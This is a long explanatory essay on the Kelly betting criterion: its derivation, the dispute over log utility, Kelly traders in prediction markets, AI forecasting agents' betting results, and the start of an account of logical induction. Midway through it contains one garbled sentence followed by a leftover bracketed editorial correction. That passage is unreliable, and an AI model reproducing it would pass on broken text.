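# The Kelly criterion in prediction markets, logical induction and geometric rationality

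## Kelly's 1956 betting rule and the dispute over why to follow it

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much money to stake on a favorable bet. A gambler who follows it stakes the fraction of current wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. John Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived the rule at Bell Labs while looking for a new meaning for a quantity in communication theory. Card counters, sports bettors and some hedge funds have used it since. The same mathematics also appears in the prices of prediction markets, in logical induction (a way of giving probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted), and in geometric rationality, Scott Garrabrant's account of how an agent should weigh its possible futures.

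The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by probability. A bet that wins 1 dollar with probability 60% and loses 1 dollar with probability 40% has an expected value of 20 cents. Few people judge large gambles this way, since losing all their money would usually hurt more than doubling it would help. Economists describe such attitudes with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent's choices maximize the expected value of that number. Someone with linear utility cares only about expected wealth. Someone with log utility, whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, values every doubling equally, so going from 1,000 dollars to 2,000 is worth as much to them as going from 1 million to 2 million.

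The simplest bet to reason about is a share, a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A share priced at 40 cents is a good buy for anyone who thinks the event is more than 40% likely, which is why traders read the price as a probability.

### The gambler with a private wire

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had defined the rate at which a noisy channel carries information. He justified the definition by proving that, with suitable encoding, messages can cross the channel at that rate with almost no errors. Kelly wanted the rate to have a meaning even when nobody encodes anything. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between equally matched teams, early enough for him to bet at the original even odds. If the results always arrive correctly, the gambler bets all his money on every game and has 2^N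 times his starting money after N games.

Now let the tip be right with probability p and wrong otherwise. Staking everything still maximizes his expected wealth, but one wrong tip leaves him broke. Suppose instead that he stakes a fixed fraction f of whatever he has. Each win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, in whatever order they come. Over many bets the share of wins settles at p, by the law of large numbers, and so his growth rate (the average change per bet in the logarithm of wealth) settles at

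g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 2p − 1. So at even odds, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

Shares work the same way. A fraction f of wealth buys f/price shares, so wealth becomes 1 − f + f/price if the event happens and 1 − f if it does not. Maximizing the expected logarithm gives

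f = (p − price) / (1 − price).

At a price of 50 cents, the formula reduces to the even-odds rule. When p is below the price, the result is negative, and the bettor should buy shares in the opposite outcome.

Substituting f = 2p − 1 into the growth rate, with logarithms to base 2, gives a maximum of 1 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is Shannon's rate for a two-symbol channel that errs with probability 1 − p. The two rates match because staking 2p − 1 on the tip has the same effect as splitting the whole bankroll, with p on the favored team and 1 − p on the other, since the two stakes partly cancel. A winning dollar returns two dollars, so wealth is multiplied by 2p if the favored team wins and by 2(1 − p) if it loses. That factor is the gambler's probability for the actual outcome divided by the one-half that the odds imply. The average logarithm of that ratio is the amount of information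 the wire carries, and each bit corresponds to one doubling of the bankroll.

Kelly extended the result to many outcomes and to odds that don't match the true probabilities. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler divides all his money according to his own probabilities, whatever the posted odds, and the wire raises his growth rate by its information rate. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the gambler must hold some money back, and the best plan can include a few bets that lose money on average.

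### A coin with a 60% chance of heads

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets are at even odds, the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth. With natural logarithms, the growth rate is 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8, or about 2% a toss, which doubles the money roughly every 34 tosses. The table shows what happens to 1 dollar over 100 tosses at different stakes.

| Stake on each toss | Growth rate per toss | Median wealth after 100 tosses | Mean wealth after 100 tosses |
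|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (half Kelly) | 1.5% | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.0% | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 40% | −0.24% | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 100% | ruin | $0 | $83 million |

Betting half the Kelly stake keeps about three quarters of the growth rate. Betting double the Kelly stake makes the growth rate slightly negative, since the break-even stake is about 39%. The mean, however, keeps rising with the stake. In the last row, the bettor ends with 2^100 dollars with a probability of about 1 in 15 sextillion and with nothing otherwise, which averages to 83 million dollars. More than 99% of people who bet this way are ruined within ten tosses.

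Kelly proved that in an endless game his gambler will, with probability one, eventually get and stay ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the comparison to rivals who vary the fraction, a case Kelly had left open. The coin illustrates the argument. If the rival stakes a fraction x on heads, heads multiplies the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's by (1 + x)/1.2, and tails by (1 − x)/0.8. The expected multiplier is 0.6(1 + x)/1.2 + 0.4(1 − x)/0.8, which equals 1 whatever x is. So the ratio never grows on average, even if the rival changes x from toss to toss by any system, and at any given date the rival has at most a one-in-ten chance of holding ten times the Kelly bettor's money.

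Breiman showed that, for repeated independent bets, the ratio of a rival's wealth to the log-maximizing bettor's converges to a finite limit, and that this limit is zero if the rival's shortfalls in expected logarithm add up without bound. He also showed that the log-maximizing bettor expects to reach a distant enough wealth target in fewer bets than anyone playing an essentially different strategy. Both theorems concern the long run. For a fixed number of bets and a fixed target, he found other strategies with a better chance of reaching the target.

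The Kelly bettor's long-run advantage can also take a long time to appear. After 100 tosses of the coin, a half-Kelly bettor is still ahead of a Kelly bettor about 30% of the time. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* makes the same point about business ventures and undiversified speculative shares, where the wait is long because the risks are large.

### Blackjack, Wall Street and fractional Kelly

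The mathematician Edward Thorp brought the rule to gamblers. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, recalls that Shannon showed him Kelly's paper at MIT in 1960, shortly after Thorp had worked out the theory of card counting. In blackjack he bet a percentage of his bankroll roughly equal to his percentage edge, and somewhat less in practice, because a counter has to keep making small losing bets while waiting for good cards. He published the method in *Beat the Dealer* in 1962, then applied it to securities, where by his own count he made $80 billion worth of bets over thirty years.

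Still, Thorp argues for fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed fraction, such as half, of the Kelly stake. One reason is that the bankroll swings less. In his continuous approximation, a full Kelly bettor has a 1 in 2 chance of falling to half the starting bankroll at some point, while a half-Kelly bettor has a 1 in 8 chance. Most players he knew of gladly gave up a quarter of their growth for the smaller swings.

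The other reason to bet less than full Kelly is that bettors can misjudge their edge. Suppose the coin's true chance of heads is 55% and the bettor believes it is 60%. The 20% stake now earns a growth rate of almost zero, with large swings, whereas the half-Kelly stake of 10% would maximize growth. Overestimating an edge is a worse mistake than underestimating it, because it can lose the bankroll rather than just slow its growth. Thorp thinks overestimates are also more likely, because good systems attract imitators and some apparent edges were only patterns in old data. *Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same two reasons for its advice. In a market, betting half Kelly is also equivalent to betting full Kelly with a probability halfway between one's own estimate and the price.

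### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorem but denied that it gave him any reason to follow the rule. He argued this in 1971 and again in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), which is written almost entirely in words of one syllable. There he grants that the log maximizer will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". But Samuelson was betting to suit his own taste for risk, and ending up with less money than the log maximizer doesn't show that he bet badly by that standard.

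With the coin, someone whose utility is the square root of wealth maximizes 0.6√(1 + f) + 0.4√(1 − f), which gives a stake of about 38%. Someone whose utility is −1/wealth, which is more cautious than log utility, stakes about 10%. More tosses do not change either number. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, and the tosses are independent, so the expected utility of a hundred tosses is the factor for one toss raised to the hundredth power. The best stake for one toss is therefore the best stake for all of them. The same reasoning applies to −1/wealth.

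A Kelly bettor is ahead of the 38% bettor about 82% of the time after 100 tosses and about 99.9% of the time after 1,000. Median wealth after 100 tosses is $7.49 for the Kelly bettor and $1.11 for the 38% bettor. But to someone with square-root utility, the Kelly plan for 100 tosses is worth as much as a sure $20 and the 38% plan as much as a sure $50, and this gap widens with every further toss.

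Very unlikely runs of luck drive the result. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026; this Samuelson is Larry, of Yale) find that each long-horizon investor with a utility of this family holds a Kelly portfolio built for a distorted set of probabilities. On the coin, the square-root bettor acts like a Kelly bettor who expects 69% heads, because runs with about that share of heads dominate the expected utility even as they become vanishingly rare. The −1/wealth bettor fears bad runs and acts as if heads came up 55% of the time. Log utility is the boundary case with no distortion. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether it is sensible to base decisions on events that almost surely will not occur, and it is hard to see how more mathematics could settle that question.

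Kelly had written that the reason for his rule has "nothing to do with the value function" a gambler attaches to money. He used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. He contrasted this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest the winnings. That man should maximize expected value each week, whatever his feelings about money, because his winnings don't compound. But Kelly also conceded that if the game stops after N bets, the choice of stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with possessing a fortune. Samuelson's objection fifteen years later was mostly the same point, that a theorem about an endless series of bets doesn't settle what a gambler should want at the end of a finite one.

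Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts Samuelson's theoretical points but defends using the Kelly rule in practice. His simulation supports both sides. It starts with $1,000, places 700 successive bets, each with a 14% edge, and repeats this 1,000 times. The median final bankroll was $17,269 for full Kelly and $8,043 for half Kelly. Full Kelly passed $100,000 in 166 runs and half Kelly in only one, but full Kelly's worst run reduced the $1,000 to $18. Ziemba reports that Samuelson's letters to him suggested that half Kelly, or utility of −1/wealth, fits the data better than full Kelly.

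### The argument on LessWrong

In 2021 the dispute resurfaced on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and decision theory. In *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM emphasized that bets are repeated. One example, from the physicist Ole Peters, is a stock that each day rises 50% or falls 40% with equal chance. It gains on average, but one rise and one fall leave only 90 cents of each dollar. An investor who keeps a tenth of their wealth in the stock, rebalancing daily, ends the same two days with 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008 times their starting wealth. People who bet repeatedly have to allow for this effect of compounding, and the Kelly criterion is one way to do so.

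Abram Demski (2021), in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, replied that repetition alone changes nothing. For someone with linear utility, the expected product of independent returns is the product of the expected returns, so the best plan for a hundred bets is to make the best single bet a hundred times, with everything one has. If that looks insane over a hundred tosses, the fault lies in linear utility, and it was there on the first toss. (Garrabrant's argument from fairness among one's possible selves also applies to a single bet, by a different route.)

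A better defense is that nearly all long runs of the coin have close to 60% heads, so it makes sense to plan for those. Demski answers with a fair coin that triples the stake on heads and takes it on tails. A bettor who starts with 100 dollars and stakes half their money on each of 100 tosses ends with 100 dollars after 50 heads, 400 after 51 and 25 after 49. The average of the last two amounts is well above 100. Over more tosses, the proportion of heads gets closer to one half, but the number of heads above or below half still tends to grow, and each head in place of a tail multiplies the final amount by four.

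John Wentworth, another member of the forum, argued more carefully that over a long run, the Kelly stake maximizes the median, or any other fixed percentile, of wealth. This argument does not assume log utility, but it holds only over a long run. On a single toss of the 60% coin, the stake with the highest median is 100%. Demski's more basic objection is that the median is a poor goal in general, since a person who maximizes it is indifferent to how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Maximizing the 2nd percentile also fails, because anyone facing an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster would then be indifferent between all their options.

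Peters defends Kelly more ambitiously, as part of a program called ergodicity economics. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2011) objects to averaging over parallel possibilities, since no one lives through them all, and instead averages over time along a single path. When wealth compounds, it has no stable time average, but its growth rate does, and maximizing that rate gives the Kelly rule without invoking utility. Demski finds this arbitrary because looking at ratios of wealth rather than differences already amounts to taking the logarithm. He adds that the method also requires choosing which endless sequence of bets a single decision belongs to.

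His charge of arbitrariness looks right to me-free arithmetic as well as to intuition, because other long-run measures give other answers.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues from here.]

Other long-run measures give different answers, which supports the charge. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the average log return by its standard deviation, and by that measure the best stake on the 60% coin is zero. Peters's program has some evidence about how people bet, though it leaves open how they should bet. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people's choices looked roughly logarithmic when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear when gains and losses were added to or subtracted from it.

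A result by the economist Jan Mossin, which SimonM had cited, defeats another argument that Demski had expected to succeed. The argument was that future bets can change what money is worth now, so a long enough series of them might push every risk-averse person's utility toward the logarithm. For example, someone who needs 5 dollars for the bus and has only 2.50 gains a use for the 2.50 when offered a double-or-nothing bet. But Mossin showed that for log and power utilities, planning for many bets reduces to treating each as if it were the last, so someone with square-root utility still bets according to that utility however many bets lie ahead.

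The remaining reason to follow Kelly is competition. SimonM notes that no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time, and Demski accepts this as a reason that doesn't depend on log utility, since people do like to be richer than their neighbors. The claim is too strong as stated. A rival who bets 21% on the coin is ahead of the Kelly bettor after one toss whenever it lands heads, which is 60% of the time. In the theorem behind the claim, Robert Bell and Thomas Cover obtain the one-half limit by letting the Kelly player first exchange the starting money for a random amount with the same expected value.

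So a person can follow Kelly with any utility function, or none, if they want to outgrow every rival in an endless game, reach a distant target soonest, or have the highest median wealth after many bets. If they want to maximize expected utility at a fixed date, and only their wealth limits their stakes, they need log utility to get the same rule. Demski still calls Kelly a decent rule of thumb because human well-being seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of money.

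*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, has the same starting point but recommends much bigger bets. In an even-money game with a 75% chance of winning, Kelly prescribes betting half of one's wealth. The post objects that log utility treats bankruptcy as infinitely bad, which it isn't for a young doctor who has no savings but can expect future earnings. If those earnings are worth 20% of current wealth, counting them raises the stake to 60% of current wealth, and if they exceed current wealth, the stake rises to all of it. The arithmetic is correct, but as a commenter pointed out, this is still the Kelly rule, applied to a bankroll that includes future earnings. The post's other claim, that choosing to maximize the growth rate is itself a choice of values, restates Demski's reply to Peters. The post also grants that most people have no edge in liquid markets, and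 that a 65-year-old with large savings and little future income could reasonably bet close to Kelly.

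## Prediction markets whose traders follow the Kelly rule

Kelly's gambler takes the odds as given, but in a prediction market, where people trade shares in future events, the traders' own bets set the odds. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) works out what happens when every trader follows the Kelly criterion. The paper assumes that the exchange takes no cut, and that traders treat the price as fixed when they place their orders and learn nothing from it.

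### How the price forms

Suppose trader i owns a part w_i of all the money in the market, so that the parts add up to 1, and believes that the event has probability p_i. Let m be the price of a share. A trader whose p_i is above m spends the Kelly fraction (p_i − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth. At m dollars a share, this buys

w_i (p_i − m) / (m(1 − m))

shares. A trader whose p_i is below m buys shares in the opposite outcome, at a price of 1 − m, and the same formula gives their number with a minus sign. Each dollar the exchange pays out comes from one buyer on each side, so it can fill every order only if the two sides want equally many shares. The quantities above must then sum to zero, which gives

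m = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_n p_n.

This is a wealth-weighted price: the average of the traders' probabilities, each weighted by the trader's part of total wealth.

Suppose two traders have 60 dollars each. One thinks the event is 80% likely, the other thinks it is 40% likely, and the price is 60 cents. The optimist stakes half their money, 30 dollars, and gets 50 shares. The pessimist stakes a third, 20 dollars, and gets 50 shares against the event at 40 cents each. If the event happens, the optimist ends with 80 dollars and the pessimist with 40. The optimist now owns two thirds of the money, so if the traders bet on a similar event with the same beliefs, the price will be about 67 cents. If the event doesn't happen, the optimist ends with 30 dollars and the pessimist with 90, and the next price will be 50 cents.

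### Wealth as a record of accuracy

The optimist's money grew by a factor of 80/60, which is their probability divided by the price. This holds in general. Putting the Kelly stake into the formula for a bettor's wealth gives a multiplier of p_i/m if the event happens and (1 − p_i)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. Either way, a trader's wealth changes by the factor

(own probability of what happened) / (market's probability of what happened).

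Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, has the same form. Suppose an observer starts with probability w_i that trader i has the right forecast. After the event happens, the observer's new probability is w_i p_i divided by the sum of w_j p_j over all traders. That sum is the price, so the new probability equals trader i's new share of the wealth.

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) uses Kelly betting to compare forecasts that change over time. In its example, Bob and Alice start with $50 each and forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob gives the home team 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. If the home team wins, ordinary average scores rate them equally. But if they bet against each other by the Kelly rule and adjust their bets each quarter, Alice takes $9.45 from Bob whoever wins the game,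 because he twice moves to her forecast after she has bet on it.

The multiplier also limits how badly the market can do. The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so higher is better. Let S_i be trader i's total log score over many rounds and S the total for the market price. Multiplying the factors from every round shows that trader i ends with a part w_i × exp(S_i − S) of the money. Nobody can own more than all of it, so this is at most 1, and taking logarithms gives

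S_i − S ≤ ln(1/w_i).

For the best trader, the left side is the market's regret, or how far its total score falls short of theirs. In terms of log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, the market's total exceeds trader i's by at most ln(1/w_i). With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is ln 100, or about 4.6, over the whole history, however many rounds there are. The proof assumes nothing about how outcomes are produced, so it holds even if an adversary picks them, but it does require every trader to bet Kelly. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that if a non-Kelly trader has the better forecasts, a Kelly bettor with worse ones may still accumulate the money and make the price less accurate.

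They also simulated 100 traders who started with equal wealth and random beliefs between 0 and 1, and who bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of one half. No trader changed their mind, yet the price followed the observed frequency closely. After 15 rounds, 10 of which had gone "yes", the distribution of wealth across beliefs almost exactly matched the probabilities that a Bayesian with no initial view would assign after seeing the same results.

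Fractional Kelly fits the same scheme. Half Kelly's equivalence to a belief halfway to the price extends to any fraction λ, because λ(p − m)/(1 − m) is the full Kelly stake for someone with the belief

p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m.

At a price of 60 cents, a quarter-Kelly trader who believes 80% acts like a full Kelly trader who believes 65%. So besides reducing swings, staking a fraction λ of the Kelly bet can express how much a trader trusts their own estimate over the price. If the estimate rests on 10 observations and the trader thinks the price reflects 30, λ should be a quarter. The price becomes an average of traders' beliefs weighted by wealth times λ, so traders who trust their own estimates more count for more. When all 100 simulated traders staked a fifth of the Kelly bet, the price kept fluctuating, like a frequency that gives each past round 4% less weight than the one after it.

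### When accuracy decides who survives

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with accurate beliefs until those traders set prices. Milton Friedman used it in the 1950s to argue that markets are efficient. For Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, the hypothesis is a theorem. If one trader has a higher expected log score than everyone else, that trader ends up with all the money with probability one.

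With other kinds of traders, the result depends on what they can choose and trade. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) recounts a 1992 result by Lawrence Blume and David Easley that if everyone saves at the same rate, those who maximize expected log wealth eventually own everything, but if nobody does so, less accurate traders can end up richest. Sandroni showed that accuracy does win in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible contingency, if they choose their own savings and discount the future equally. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that survival in such markets depends only on beliefs and discount factors, not on attitudes to risk. Because people sell their claims on futures they think unlikely, someone who keeps giving low probabilities to what happens ends up with little to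 consume, however cautious they are. In incomplete markets, accurate traders can fail to win, and real prediction markets cover only a few of the risks people face. In later work on asset prices, Blume and Easley found that the conditions for survival in these papers are necessary but not sufficient.

Even when selection works, it doesn't always make the price accurate. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014) simulated two traders betting on an event with a true probability of 60%. One trader believes the probability is 30%, and the other believes it is 80%. Under full Kelly, the 80% trader takes all the money and the price settles at 80 cents. When both stake only a hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survive. The 30% trader then holds about 40% of the wealth on average and the 80% trader about 60%, and the average price is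 60 cents, which is more accurate than either trader's belief.

Overbetting explains the difference. When the 30% trader is nearly broke, the price is close to 80 cents, so betting against the event is a good idea. But the full Kelly stake is far too large for an event that is 60% likely, and it shrinks the trader's wealth by about 8% a round. Half the Kelly stake would grow it by about 10% a round, and the price would fall as the trader recovered. Smaller stakes therefore keep the less accurate trader in the market, where the two traders' errors partly cancel. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the same criticism of standard selection models, in which the most accurate trader ends up with all the wealth and opposite biases no longer offset each other.

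Kets and colleagues conjectured the limit for very small stakes from simulations but did not prove it. The limit also requires the true probability to lie between the traders' beliefs. If both beliefs are too high, the trader with the lower one ends up with all the money, whatever the stakes. The traders in the model also never learn, so the survival of traders who disagree matters more than it would in practice.

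### What real prices reflect

Whether the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief depends on how people bet. Charles Manski warned in 2006 that if traders care only about expected profit, the price is a quantile of their beliefs and can be far from the mean. Suppose the price is m and equally rich traders each stake everything they have. Those who put the event's probability above m buy shares at m, and the rest buy opposite shares at 1 − m. The two sides match when the fraction of traders on the first side equals m. So if 70% of traders put the probability at 71% and the other 30% put it at 1%, the price is 70 cents although the mean belief is 50%. By the same reasoning, a price of 70 cents is compatible with any mean belief from about 49% to 91%. Kets and colleagues cite other work finding that the price is still roughly the average belief for risk-averse traders in general, so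 the problem is worst when people bet recklessly.

*Interpreting prediction markets* (Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid, 2012) simulates Kelly bettors who arrive one at a time and trade with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it after each trade. The price was far from the traders' mean belief after almost every trade, but its average over time stayed close to that mean.

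In real markets, some traders have much more weight than others. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analyzed trades in the 2024 election markets on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange that supplied the data. Traders with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of users but made 79% of the volume, and they earned 1.5% on the dollars they traded. People who traded once lost 56%. Traders were 86% male and half were under 30, but among those with more than 100 trades, the direction of bets was unrelated to the politics of their home area.

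This fits a market in which accurate traders carry the most weight, though the data cover one month and measure trading volume, not wealth. In the national race, Kalshi's average Brier score (the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better) was 0.185, while three poll-based models averaged between 0.241 and 0.252. But this is a single election, and any forecaster who gave Donald Trump a higher chance scored better because he won. Kalshi also did better in all seven battleground states, but in 24 House races with little money at stake, the FiveThirtyEight model scored 0.192 and Kalshi 0.241.

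A rich trader can move the price away from everyone else's view. In the Kelly model, a trader who has a tenth of the money and believes the probability is 90% raises the price to 54 cents if the rest average 50%. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found a similar pattern in simulations with more varied traders. The distortion grew with the large trader's budget and the size of their error, and lasted longer when others followed the price or learned slowly. In 2024 one trader reportedly bet more than 30 million dollars on Trump on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's in the final month, but Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of that gap he caused.

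### Forecasters and AI agents that bet

Some forecasters use the Kelly rule directly. Manifolio, a calculator for the play-money site Manifold Markets, turns a user's probability into a Kelly stake. AI trading agents also use the rule, usually in fractional form. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probabilities are only estimates. They replayed its past decisions on Polymarket under different staking rules. Betting 10 dollars on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7%, and betting in proportion to the apparent edge lost 55.5%. After filters removed the riskier bets, flat stakes lost 4.7% and quarter-Kelly stakes gained 15.9%.

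That gain comes from only 42 trades, some of them not yet settled. The agent's forecasts also had a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. A staking rule is unlikely to make such forecasts profitable for long. Wang and colleagues also report an experiment in which six language models each traded 10,000 dollars on Kalshi for 57 days, setting their own stakes. All six lost between 16% and 31%.

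Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, ask why forecasters who are more accurate than the price still lose money. (Kagan works at Kalshi Research.) Their answer is that the stakes should match the score on which the forecaster is better. For the Brier score, this means buying shares of each outcome in proportion to the forecast minus the price. If p, m and t are the lists of forecasts, prices and true probabilities, buying 2(p − m) shares has an expected profit of

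|m − t|² − |p − t|² + |p − m|²,

where each term is a sum of squared differences over the outcomes. The first two terms are the forecaster's advantage on the Brier score and the third is never negative. So in a market with no trading costs, a forecaster who beats the price on this score makes money on average. They prove a similar result for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule that gives forecasters the best expected score only if they report what they believe.

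They also give an example in which an accurate forecaster loses money by betting Kelly.

| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True probability | Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 80% | 10% | 0.8 |
| B | 32% | 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| C | 4% | 10% | 80% | 0.4 |

The forecast has a better Brier score than the price because its squared distance to the true probabilities is 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the price. Yet the Kelly bettor loses 28% on average. Gu and colleagues attribute this loss to Kelly's assumption that the forecast probabilities are the true ones.

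The example is correct, but it doesn't contradict the theory of Kelly betting. A Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by the forecast probability of the actual outcome divided by its price, so in a frictionless market the growth rate is the forecaster's expected log score minus the price's. Here the scores are about −2.73 and −2.09, so the bettor should lose according to the theory. The forecaster gave 4% to something that happens 80% of the time, which the log score penalizes much more than the Brier score does. If a forecast has a better expected log score than the price, a Kelly bettor using it has a positive expected profit even if the forecast is imperfect, because wealth that grows in expected logarithm also grows on average. Kelly betting therefore has the same kind of guarantee for the log score as the new rule has for the Brier score.

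The tests used 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI systems (some were the same model with different prompts) on events from Kalshi and Polymarket. They simulated bets at the recorded prices, assuming the bets didn't move them. With Brier-based stakes, the best version of Gemini 3.1 Pro returned 38.9%, Claude Fable 5 29.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.7%. Ten of the 18 systems made money, six of them by a statistically significant margin. Kelly stakes performed very badly and wiped out the whole bankroll for many systems.

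The Kelly result is hard to trust, however, because the formula given for the stakes divides the gap between forecast and price by 1 − price even for bets against the event, when it should divide by the price. If the price is 90 cents and the forecast is 60%, the correct stake is a third of the bankroll, but the formula gives three times the bankroll. The simulation allowed borrowing to place such bets, which a correct Kelly stake never requires. The comparison shows how dangerous very large bets are, but it is weak evidence of how Kelly bettors with these forecasts would have done.

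In the live test, Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, again with Brier-based stakes. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets and turned $200 into $360.67, a return of 80%, or 24% without the three best and three worst trades. A market on the number of executive orders in a week made $19.23, about 12% of the profit. The pilot shows that the method can avoid a loss over a month with real fees and thin order books, but a few lucky trades could have produced much of the return.

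## Logical induction: a market that prices mathematical statements

Prediction markets usually deal with future events. The statement "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" is already true or false, and anyone with a computer can check it. Before checking, though, a sensible person would give it a probability of about 10%. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe a market that produces such probabilities. They present it as extending Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock's market of Kelly bettors to every sentence of a formal language.

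Ordinary probability theory does not allow the 10%. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, that fact is provable, and in logic any statement implies a provable one. So "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The usual defense of these laws has the same flaw. The defense is that people who break them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But a bookie who has computed the digit can also take money from anyone who hasn't, so by this standard only someone who knows every logical fact is rational. Garrabrant and his co-authors still judge beliefs by whether bettors can profit from them, but they count only bettors with limited computing time.

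### What it takes to exploit the market

Each day a computer program gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A deductive process also publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

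A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. A strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far, including today's, into orders to buy or sell. The trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so their shares may never pay out. The definition therefore uses "worlds" to value a trader's holdings. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it agrees with everything on the list so far and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

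Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks a growing but finite sum. From then on every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader who buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 of B at 30 cents has spent 5 dollars. Once "A or B" is on the list, the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

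The lower limit excludes traders that profit only by taking ever larger risks. If a trader buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100, then 1,000, and so on, its possible losses have no limit, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

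### The sentence about its own price

Arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the prices. We can therefore write a sentence that amounts to "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth a dollar. Otherwise, it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or more makes money at every price, and no price balances the trader's orders.

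Garrabrant and colleagues block this by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader may buy one share at 40 cents and sell one at 60, but its order must then be zero at some price in between, and the market can use that price. In effect, traders can read prices only to finite precision.

For a series of such sentences, one about each day's price, the price on that day converges to the threshold. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 tomorrow morning. The claim becomes false if you grow confident in it and true if you come to doubt it, so your probability is pushed toward 80%.

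### Building a logical inductor

The construction starts from a list of all efficiently computable traders. A computer can produce this list by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that runs over its limit counts as placing no order. The algorithm then has three parts.

The first is a budgeting step, which takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. In each plausible world, the trader's available money is b plus the value of its past trades there. The step multiplies the day's whole order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

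1 / max(1, loss from today's order / available money).

The step leaves an order unchanged if the trader can afford it in every plausible world, and otherwise shrinks it until the trader can. If the trader's original orders have already produced a loss of b or more in a world that was plausible at the time, the step cancels all the trader's later orders.

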